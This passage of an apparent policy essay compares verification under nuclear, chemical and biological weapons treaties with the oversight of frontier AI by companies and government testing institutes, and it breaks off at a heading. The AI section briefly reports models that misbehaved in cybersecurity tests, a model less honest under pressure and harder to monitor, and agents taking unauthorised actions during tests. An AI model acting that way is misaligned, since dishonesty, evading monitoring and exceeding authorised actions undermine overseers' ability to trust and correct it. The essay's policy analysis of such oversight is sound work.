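Verdier goes further and argues that if the superpowers had disarmed to satisfy India, they could have driven other members away. Allies gave up the bomb partly because American or Soviet weapons protected them, and they might have reconsidered without that protection. On this argument, the inequality that offended India helped to keep Norway, Japan and others in. He cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran as states that stepped up their programmes when Soviet guarantees lost credibility. Iran is a weak example, since it was never a Soviet ally, but the logic holds for states that did depend on a protector.

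Pakistan stayed out more because of India than because of the five. For years its leaders offered to sign if India did, as Verdier's account of rivalry predicts. Officials in Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, object instead that the treaty has not stopped neighbours from cheating. They can point to Iraq, a treaty member that, according to Verdier, ran a secret weapons programme with seven thousand staff for nearly a decade without inspectors finding it. Putting the five under inspection would not answer Israel's complaint that the checks on its neighbours are too weak.

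### The Additional Protocol

Iraq's secret programme exposed a gap in the safeguards. Inspectors could confirm that declared material had not been diverted, but they had little power to look for undeclared material and plants. The agency adopted the model Additional Protocol in 1997 to close that gap. A state that accepts it reports on its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may take environmental samples and visit a much wider range of places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

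The protocol is a better test of alienation than the original treaty because states can decline it. Existing members that adopt it accept more checks, while the five nuclear-weapon states still disarm at their own pace. All five have accepted protocols, but on terms that protect their military secrets. The American protocol lets the government refuse inspectors access on national security grounds.

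More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. Brazil and Egypt are the most prominent states that have refused it, and both cite inequality. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy ruled out any extension of its NPT duties until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarming. Egypt says it will not take on new duties while Israel remains outside the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, which includes many states that have accepted the protocol, insists that it stay voluntary, so review conferences have not been able to make it the standard for everyone.

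Brazil also has legitimate secrets to keep from inspectors. It enriches uranium with centrifuges it developed itself and is building a nuclear-powered submarine. When inspectors visited its Resende plant in 2004, it kept the centrifuges behind panels, saying it wanted to protect its technology. A government with such secrets might dislike the protocol even if the five nuclear-weapon states disarmed. A regional dispute explains much of Egypt's position. Argentina has not accepted the protocol either.

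### Suppliers make an exception for India

India's 1974 test also led exporters to coordinate. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. Cooperation lapsed for thirteen years, but in 1992 the members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states only if the buyer put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. A state outside the NPT could no longer have both nuclear weapons and a foreign-supplied power industry.

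In September 2008 the group exempted India from that condition at the United States' urging. India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants, put the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its halt on nuclear testing. It decided for itself which plants counted as civilian, and listed 14 of its 22 power reactors. India had refused the treaty for forty years, yet it got much of the trade that Article IV promises to members while keeping its nuclear weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted the exemption before giving way.

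The exemption made the regime more unequal without changing the treaty's text, so it is close to an experiment. No member left the NPT over it, and states kept accepting tougher inspections. About 90 had the Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2008, and some 50 more have brought it into force since. If the five's favouritism generally discouraged non-nuclear states from taking on further duties, the number should have stopped rising.

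The reaction came from Pakistan. Since 2009 it has used the consensus rule of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to block negotiations on a treaty to end production of nuclear material for bombs. It has repeatedly cited the exemption, arguing that India can now import uranium for power stations and reserve its own for weapons, so a freeze on production would lock in an Indian advantage. Here a discriminatory decision has clearly made the regime harder to extend, though the objection comes from India's rival.

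### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

States frustrated with the five have also written their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every party on the same terms. It entered into force in January 2021. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a research project of Norwegian People's Aid, counted 74 parties and 25 further signatories at the end of 2025. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, puts the total at 101 states by the treaty's first Review Conference.

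About half the world's states have now signed or ratified this treaty, which is good evidence of discontent with slow disarmament. But no nuclear-armed state has joined, and a state's alliances predict very well whether it opposes the treaty. The Monitor lists 44 opponents and identifies 42 states that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's. Three-quarters of the opponents are European, while all African states support the treaty in some form.

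Supporters of the ban have not abandoned the NPT. The ban treaty's preamble calls the NPT the cornerstone of the regime, and its parties must keep at least the safeguards they already have. The ban treaty does not require them to adopt the Additional Protocol, and critics regard this as a missed chance.

The best evidence on whether this grievance makes states refuse inspections comes from the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states that has pressed the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm since 1998.

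| Member of the coalition | Additional Protocol in force? | Ban treaty at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No | Signed, not ratified |
| Egypt | No | Not signed |
| Ireland | Yes, since 2004 | Party |
| Mexico | Yes, since 2011 | Party |
| New Zealand | Yes, since 1998 | Party |
| South Africa | Yes, since 2002 | Party |

All six states object to the unequal rules. Four took the objection furthest by ratifying a rival treaty, and all four have accepted the stricter inspections. Brazil and Egypt have done neither. Six states are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that resentment of the five nuclear-weapon states isn't enough to explain a refusal. Brazil and Egypt each have a further reason, related to their technology or region.

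### The Review Conference of 2026

NPT parties review the treaty about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three conferences in a row had never failed before, although the parties came close to agreement.

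A dispute over Iran was the immediate cause of the 2026 NPT Review Conference's failure. The United States wanted the document to declare that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the text to the meeting. Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the three failures came from a single regional dispute: the Middle East in 2015, Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026.

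On that reading, the unequal bargain had little to do with the failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also names Iran as the main cause but finds a second problem, that the five worked together to weaken the sections on disarmament despite disagreeing about almost everything else. According to the United Nations, the last draft no longer mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START (the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February 2026), or the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

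Ireland, speaking for the New Agenda Coalition of non-nuclear states, said it had expected more flexibility from the five nuclear-weapon states, given how much others had shown. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five it was wrong to assume that others would keep their non-proliferation promises if the five ignored their own. But the coalition did not block the document. The majority seems to have been ready to accept a text that asked less of the five than it wanted.

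The failure also deprived them of a small step towards peer review. The draft provided for structured, in-person discussions of the five nuclear powers' national reports at the next conference, in 2031. Other parties would have questioned the five on the subject where they most clearly judge themselves. The United States proposed saving the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. Chatham House reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked the proposal, which China called selective.

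Diplomats from 130 states, roughly two-thirds of the membership, took part. Some of the absent governments may simply have lacked the staff or money to send anyone to New York for a month.

### Might Iran leave?

A second withdrawal is now a real possibility. Iranian MPs were debating one in mid-November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later the chairman of the parliament's national security committee said the bills were ready and needed only a decision from the country's leaders, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said the treaty still bound Iran as long as it was a member. Article X of the treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal.

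Iran has often complained of double standards, and it has an unusually concrete case to point to, since two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, bombed its safeguarded plants. But the talk of withdrawal grew out of a war, and Iran's own safeguards record makes it a weak example to cite in favor of better verification. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. If Iran left, that would show that attacks can drive a member out, but it would show much less about the effect of unequal inspection.

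Elsewhere, the pressure comes from states that benefit from the inequality. The Monitor reports that discussion of acquiring nuclear weapons intensified during 2025 and early 2026 in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, which all rely on American protection. Verdier's results suggest that doubts about this protection would cause trouble there, and that trouble would not come from the kind of objection to an unfair process that Franck describes.

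### Does slow disarmament cost the five cooperation?

Many diplomats believe unequal nuclear rules kept states out, and Nakamitsu's warning is typical. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined this belief in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, an article in the journal International Security (2012/13). He found that supporters and sceptics had mostly asserted their positions without explaining how disarmament would affect other states' cooperation on nonproliferation. Disarmament might encourage cooperation because states return favours, because they care about fairness, or because it weakens the idea that nuclear weapons bring status. It might also do harm if allies lost confidence in their protector. Knopf judged that disarmament could plausibly help with some states but was unlikely to be the main influence on most decisions.

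Sceptics reply that the five have already tested the link. Christopher Ford, an American arms control official, argued in 2009 that Washington had cut its arsenal deeply and gained little cooperation in return. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and, by the Monitor's estimate, 12,187 at the start of 2026, yet Egypt and Brazil still refuse the protocol. A defender of the link might reply that the number of warheads available for use has risen every year since 2017, and that governments may care more about whether arsenals are growing or shrinking than about the total.

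Matthew Kroenig's *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016) compares the size of the American arsenal over time with other states' decisions to seek nuclear weapons, their exports of sensitive nuclear technology and their votes in the Security Council. It finds no statistical relationship after accounting for security and economic conditions. The test could miss a real link because the American stockpile has shrunk for most of the period since the late 1960s, which makes its size little more than a proxy for the year. Brazil also objects to the lack of any commitment to reach zero, which arsenal size doesn't measure.

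The unequal rules seem to have had little effect on whether states joined. Most of the states that objected loudest eventually ratified, and rivalries explain Pakistan's absence and part of India's better than unequal inspection does. But much of the membership joined because of security guarantees and the threat of losing nuclear fuel, so the 191 ratifications don't show that every member endorsed the bargain.

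The effect of unequal rules on whether states accept further duties is easier to see, though it is limited to a few states. Brazil and Egypt have cited the record of the five recognized nuclear powers, or Israel's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a reason to refuse stricter inspections, and Pakistan has done the same with the proposed treaty on bomb material. They could refuse because each new duty required their consent and nobody was offering them protection or reactors in exchange. Their most frequent complaint is about who may possess nuclear weapons, and opening more American or Russian plants to inspectors would not address it.

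## Do checks that apply to everyone draw more states in?

The chemical and biological weapons treaties each ban a whole class of weapon on the same terms for every party, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. This allows a comparison that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not, because that treaty never had a version with equal terms for all parties.

### Inspectors for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, according to the Arms Control Association. Israel has signed it without ratifying, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, checks compliance.

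Checks under the Chemical Weapons Convention start from declarations. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin that have almost no use outside weapons, while Schedule 3 includes chemicals made in bulk, such as phosgene. Each year, states with relevant plants declare what those plants did with these chemicals in the past year and what they expect to do in the next. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 101 states that filed for 2024, 11 of them only to report that they had nothing to declare. A quarter of the 101 missed the deadline. Belgium was a day late and Kuwait almost a year late, and these delays seem to reflect slow paperwork more than protest.

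Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites and compare what they find with the declarations. The American Chemical Society describes these routine visits as cooperative. By June 2014 the OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries and had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. In its latest budget decision, the OPCW (2025) approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. If there are still about 5,000 sites, visiting each one once would take about 24 years at 210 visits a year, although inspectors return to the riskiest plants more often.

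Some inspected states want more inspections. In a statement on the *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India urged a return to 241 inspections a year, the number before the COVID-19 pandemic, and suggested using leftover funds if money ran short. India has a large chemical industry, so it was asking for more inspections of its own plants as well as other countries'.

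Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any party that suspects cheating request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, declared or not. The inspected state can shield unrelated secrets but cannot turn the inspectors away, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 24 years, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years. Unlike a routine inspection, a challenge inspection requires one government to formally accuse another and risk being wrong.

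India and Pakistan, which both refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996 and 1997. India declared a chemical stockpile that it had denied having, and destroyed it under inspection by 2009. This supports the case for equal checks, since India had refused unequal ones for decades. But chemical weapons mattered far less to India's security than nuclear ones. The convention also restricts trade in listed chemicals with states outside it, which gave any country with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join.

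### Self-reports for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) counts 189 parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed.

The convention has no inspectorate. A unit of four people in Geneva organises meetings and collects reports. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto an investigation.

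In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures. The forms cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants, relevant laws and any past weapons work. Nobody checks the answers. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists the weaknesses: few states take part, readers doubt that the reports are complete and accurate, the reports get little analysis, and many are not public.

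Participation has improved. CBW Events (2025), a newsletter by the researcher Richard Guthrie, records 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024, or about 60 percent of the parties. By 12 September 2025, parties had submitted another 108, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Reporting is not confined to rich countries. In the Middle East, 13 of the 19 parties had reported in at least three of the previous five years.

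Even so, a government can fill in the forms and cheat. After ratifying the convention, the Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments, ran a huge secret programme to make biological weapons. When anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Other governments suspected a military leak but could not prove it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme only in 1992. Self-review had failed badly, yet states kept joining the convention afterwards.

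### Two treaties with almost the same membership

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1993 | 1972 |
| Parties | 193 | 189 |
| Who checks | International inspectors | Nobody, apart from the states themselves |
| Latest full year of reports | 101 states, though states with no relevant plants need not file | 113 states, out of all the parties |
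| Industry inspections in 2026 | 210 | None |
| Yearly budget | €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification | About $2 million |
| Cost to the smallest contributors | About €800 a year | $21 a year |

The BWC budget of about $2.1 million is an estimate. UNODA puts the yearly bill for Djibouti, Eritrea and Somalia at $21 each, and the estimate assumes this is the UN's minimum share of 0.001 percent. The €800 is 0.001 percent of the OPCW's assessed budget.

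The two treaties' memberships differ by only four states, although one treaty sends inspectors into factories around the world and the other relies on a form that two-fifths of its parties don't return. Membership is therefore a poor measure of whether states are content with how a regime checks compliance.

States joined the chemical treaty faster than the BWC. The chemical treaty reached its present size in about 25 years, while the BWC had roughly 145 parties after almost 30. However, the chemical treaty opened just after the Cold War, when states were also joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty faster. It also had a well-funded organisation to recruit members and a trade penalty for states that stayed out.

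Six of the eight states outside the BWC have joined the chemical treaty, which has inspectors, while the BWC relies on self-reports. This is weak evidence for the alienation claim. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. The other five (Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea, Haiti and Somalia) are poor countries with small ministries, and they have had little reason to hurry to join the BWC, which offers few benefits and no penalty for staying out. North Korea has joined the BWC but not the chemical treaty, as a government that dislikes inspectors would. Egypt and Israel are outside both, so the design of the checks can't explain their absence.

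Funding is a better measure of what members want from a regime. Each year, governments are billed roughly forty times as much for the OPCW as for the BWC. But 32 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention were behind on their contributions in late 2025, so some of them support it more in principle than with money.

### The verification protocol of 2001

Discontent with self-review is clearest in the long campaign to change the BWC. In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol with compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories, investigations of suspected cheating and a new organisation to run them. By 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a nearly complete text.

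The United States rejected it in July of that year. American officials argued that biological work is so easy to hide, and so similar to ordinary medicine, that inspections would rarely catch cheating, while inspectors might learn the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Coe and Vaynman model this dilemma. Other governments disliked particular clauses but wanted to keep negotiating. CBW Events (2025) argues that the negotiations could have continued if they had not required consensus.

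A technology leader refused an external check on itself, and most other parties wanted one but did not get it. No party left the convention. The parties did little about verification for more than twenty years, and more states joined during that time.

The parties returned to the subject in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its mandate includes compliance and verification, and it allows for legally binding measures. Progress has been slow. In December 2025 the annual meeting could not agree on its programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). None of the dozen or so delegations that spoke gave explicit support to Russia's position in the dispute, CBW Events (2025) reports, and South Africa warned on behalf of the African parties that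 avoiding substantive issues could reduce confidence in the convention.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text of the group's report, including text settled only informally. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) also quotes Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warning that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Even full agreement would not create inspectors, because on verification the draft would mainly set up another working group to discuss the options.

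According to the same newsletter's daily reports, collected in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any verification to be "equal and non-discriminatory" for all parties. Russia and Iran had objected most in recent sessions, although both have called for a binding protocol in the past, so a government that speaks in favour of verification may not help bring it about. Some smaller delegations had one person in Geneva and could not follow parallel talks. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that the United States has invited other countries to join an American-led project to verify the convention with AI, which would put a technology leader in charge of the checking.

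Pakistan has stated the case against self-reports most directly. In a UN debate on weapons of mass destruction, it called the yearly reports a tool for building trust, but argued that neither they nor the UN secretary-general's procedure for investigating alleged attacks could substitute for assessing compliance or for a binding verification protocol. It objected to national reviews of autonomous weapons on very similar grounds, though there it was hard to tell principle from fear of India. Under the chemical treaty, Pakistan declares its chemical activities on time, has a declared Schedule 1 facility and accepts inspectors on its soil, so it evidently will submit to outside checks when India does too. It also wants limits on those checks, since in the same UN statement it objected to the OPCW's staff naming the culprits in chemical attacks.

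### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil both built uranium enrichment plants in secret while rejecting the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory. In 1991 they set up a joint inspectorate in Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants under a single procedure.

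| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1980 | The two military presidents sign an agreement on nuclear cooperation |
| 1983 | An elected government takes office in Argentina |
| 1985 | Civilian rule returns in Brazil, and the two presidents issue a joint declaration on nuclear policy |
| 1987–88 | The presidents visit each other's enrichment plants |
| 1991 | The two countries create ABACC and sign a further agreement that admits international inspectors |
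| 1994 | The agreement with the international inspectors takes effect |
| 1995 | Argentina joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1998 | Brazil joins |

The return to civilian government probably explains the change better than mutual inspection does, because it came first. Elected leaders in Argentina and Brazil had less use for a military nuclear programme and more for good relations with each other, and the presidents toured each other's secret plants years before formal inspections began. Chile's case also supports this reading. It too had stayed out of the treaty, and it joined in 1995, five years after returning to civilian rule, without any agency like ABACC.

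Civilian rule alone did not bring Argentina into the treaty, however. The country had elected governments for eleven years before it joined, and the first of them kept up the old objection to the treaty. Relations had also begun to improve under the generals, who signed the 1980 agreement after settling a dispute over dams on the Paraná river.

ABACC probably made it easier for Argentina and Brazil to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Once the 1991 agreements were in force, inspectors from the neighbouring country and the International Atomic Energy Agency could already see all the nuclear material in both countries. Joining the treaty then added few new checks, and officials who had attacked unequal inspection could point out that they had first accepted an equal kind. Trade is a rival explanation, because both governments wanted foreign technology and investment, and the Nuclear Suppliers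 Group's 1992 rule tied reactor sales to full inspections. We can't separate this motive from the others by looking at the order of events.

Mutual inspection did not make Argentina and Brazil more open to further checks. Neither has accepted the Additional Protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that buyers of enrichment technology could temporarily rely on a regional arrangement such as ABACC instead of the protocol, which reduced the pressure to accept it.

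In 1979 Pakistan made India a similar offer, proposing that they inspect each other's nuclear plants. Argentina and Brazil had only each other to worry about, but India's nuclear worries also included China. India refused because the arrangement would have left China out.

### Peer review of everyone

In other regimes, every member examines the others. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster, each party writes a report every three years on how it keeps its nuclear power plants safe. Other parties send written questions, and groups of countries then discuss the answers in Vienna. About 90 states belong, and roughly nine in ten parties attended the 2014 review meeting. For years Iran was the only country with a working power reactor that had not joined.

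The reviews are not very searching. Japan had been through four rounds when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. Investigators later blamed inadequate protection against tsunamis and a regulator that was part of the ministry promoting nuclear power. The reviews had not led Japan to correct either problem. The discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how hard anyone pressed. After the accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring older reactors to move closer to the safety standards for new ones. The United States and Russia were among the states that opposed it, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

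The Universal Periodic Review, which the UN Human Rights Council began in 2008, covers every UN member. Each country presents its record in a public session of three and a half hours, and any other government may make recommendations. The country under review chooses which ones to accept. All members took part in the first round. Israel missed its turn in January 2013 but appeared nine months later. The United States stayed away from its own review in November 2025, so even a review that covers every member still depends on powerful states agreeing to take part.

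Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found in *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018) that states were more lenient towards strategic partners in their peer-review recommendations, but that reviewed states were more likely to accept criticism from a partner. Peer review may therefore change behaviour more than its mild criticism suggests, but it is poorly suited to detecting something a government is trying to hide. Downs and colleagues would also predict near-complete participation in such mild reviews.

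### When only a few states hold the technology

Rules that apply equally to all states affect them unequally when few have anything to inspect. Only eight parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention ever declared a stockpile, and the United States and Russia held nearly all of the declared agents. The most sensitive permitted work is also concentrated, with only 24 of the 193 parties declaring plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026. The other 169 still vote on the budget and can request an inspection.

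The leaders accepted these terms partly because they had decided to give the weapons up. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, so inspectors were unlikely to expose anything either country meant to keep. A state that plans to continue developing a technology has more reason to resist inspections, much as the United States did in 2001 when it refused visits to its biodefence laboratories. Copying the chemical treaty's equal wording would not remove that reluctance.

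Some parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention could transfer more easily. Routine inspections don't require an accusation, which matters because no state has used its right to request an inspection of a country it accuses of cheating. Rules that protect unrelated secrets let companies and armies admit inspectors without giving them full access. States that held chemical weapons also had to reimburse the OPCW for much of the cost of verifying their destruction, and a similar charge would keep costs low for countries with nothing to inspect. All of this depends on a threshold that inspectors can measure. The chemical schedules name substances and set quantities, but a technology whose dangerous uses differ from harmless ones only in purpose would be much harder to list.

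Mutual inspection like ABACC's suits two rivals with comparable programmes. Two technology leaders could use it to reassure each other, but other states would have to trust their results unless an international body also took part, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did in South America.

Peer review can include states without the technology if they take part as questioners. Austria and Ireland have no working nuclear power plants, but both belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety and may question countries whose reactors could contaminate them. They can raise concerns and get some information, while the reactor states give up little, which is probably why those states accept the arrangement. Austria and Ireland get no access to the plants, so they still cannot confirm the answers.

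## Who checks frontier AI under company commitments and safety institutes?

Companies check their own frontier models under promises they have made since 2023, and a few governments run institutes that test some of those models, usually by invitation. No worldwide treaty gives governments a right over frontier AI similar to Austria's treaty right to question its neighbours about their reactors.

### What the companies promised

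In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven American companies, and nine more companies had joined by mid-2024. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House did not appoint anyone to check whether the companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric for the eight commitments to score 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was 54 percent in the published paper and 52 percent in another version. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven scoring zero.

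These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret, which can be sensible, scores zero on weight security. But if the eight commitments count equally, leaving out weight security raises the 52 percent average only to about 57, so such secrecy explains little of the shortfall. A foreign ministry relying on public information would have found evidence for only about half of what the companies promised.

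In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted. The signatories came from more countries this time and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, included Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it measures severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not mitigate.

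*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK government, has each company set the thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable. Companies should do this with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They may keep sensitive details from the public but should share them with these actors. This favours governments that host a frontier company. Kenya hosts none of the signatories, so its government has no comparable claim on any of them.

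### How one company's framework works

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is available only to vetted people and organisations. Like other leading developers, Anthropic published a system card, which is a technical report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long.

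Anthropic writes its own thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated the new model as having crossed the lower threshold, so it kept safeguards such as classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous requests. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and decided itself to release the model.

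Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) contains updated thresholds for automating AI research and developing novel weapons. A company may have good reason to revise its thresholds as it learns more, but a country under nuclear safeguards can't decide for itself how much plutonium counts as enough for one bomb.

Self-review has still produced some unflattering results. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and might be harder to monitor. But readers can't tell what Anthropic left out, because the public risk report is redacted.

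Some of this publishing is no longer voluntary. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The EU act also lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself. This gives the EU's 27 member states, most of which host no frontier company, a legal means of checking American developers that want to sell in Europe.

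### The British institute tests by invitation

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests what advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. Companies do not always welcome its findings. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August it found that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during its tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

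British law does not require companies to give the country's AI safety institute their models for testing. At the 2023 summit, four developers agreed to allow tests before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet done so by late April 2024. Access later improved, but the institute still depended on the companies' timetable. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI said that its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed a fix, and released the model.

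Anthropic then gave the institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September 2026, but gave access to comparable American organisations, according to the Financial Times. That month the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so American companies had not shut it out altogether.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico this was "because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

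Britain's institute comes closest to external verification of American models, because it answers to neither the companies nor Washington. But it can test the models only as long as both allow it. The policy researcher Keegan McBride said that relying on the institute beyond the next two years was "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued instead that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Britain could in principle require it for models sold there, but would have to enforce the rule against companies based in the United States.

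### American testing is external only to the company

The United States opened its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for publishing test results and did not cover every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

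President Trump expanded American testing with an executive order of 2 June 2026. It invites developers to let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency runs a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models qualify, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models by late June, while the White House was still pressing Meta to sign, according to Hale's *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026).

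CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials settled the framework's details in August but had not published them by 10 September. Groups on the left and the right wrote to ask for their release. Outsiders therefore know more about how Anthropic tests its models than about how the American government tests models.

The word "voluntary" also understates Washington's influence over the companies. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which cut off foreign users. A company that needs permission to sell abroad has reason to accept an invitation to be tested.

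| Who tests an American model | Independent of the company? | Independent of the United States? | How the tester gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's staff | No | No | They built it |
| American government testers | Yes | No | Voluntary agreements and the 2026 order |
| The British institute | Yes | Yes | The company's invitation, which Washington can discourage |
| The European Commission | Yes | Yes | Legal powers under the AI Act |

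Testing by the American government could find a danger that a company had missed or played down. But a government in Nairobi or New Delhi would have to trust American officials to report problems that might embarrass or handicap American firms.

NIST also has a stake in the industry's success. In May 2026 it renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that supports its work, and also gave it the task of promoting American AI technology, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position before the Fukushima accident. The new task makes it harder to show foreigners that NIST's testers are independent, though it does not prove that they have become lenient.

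### The network and its absentees

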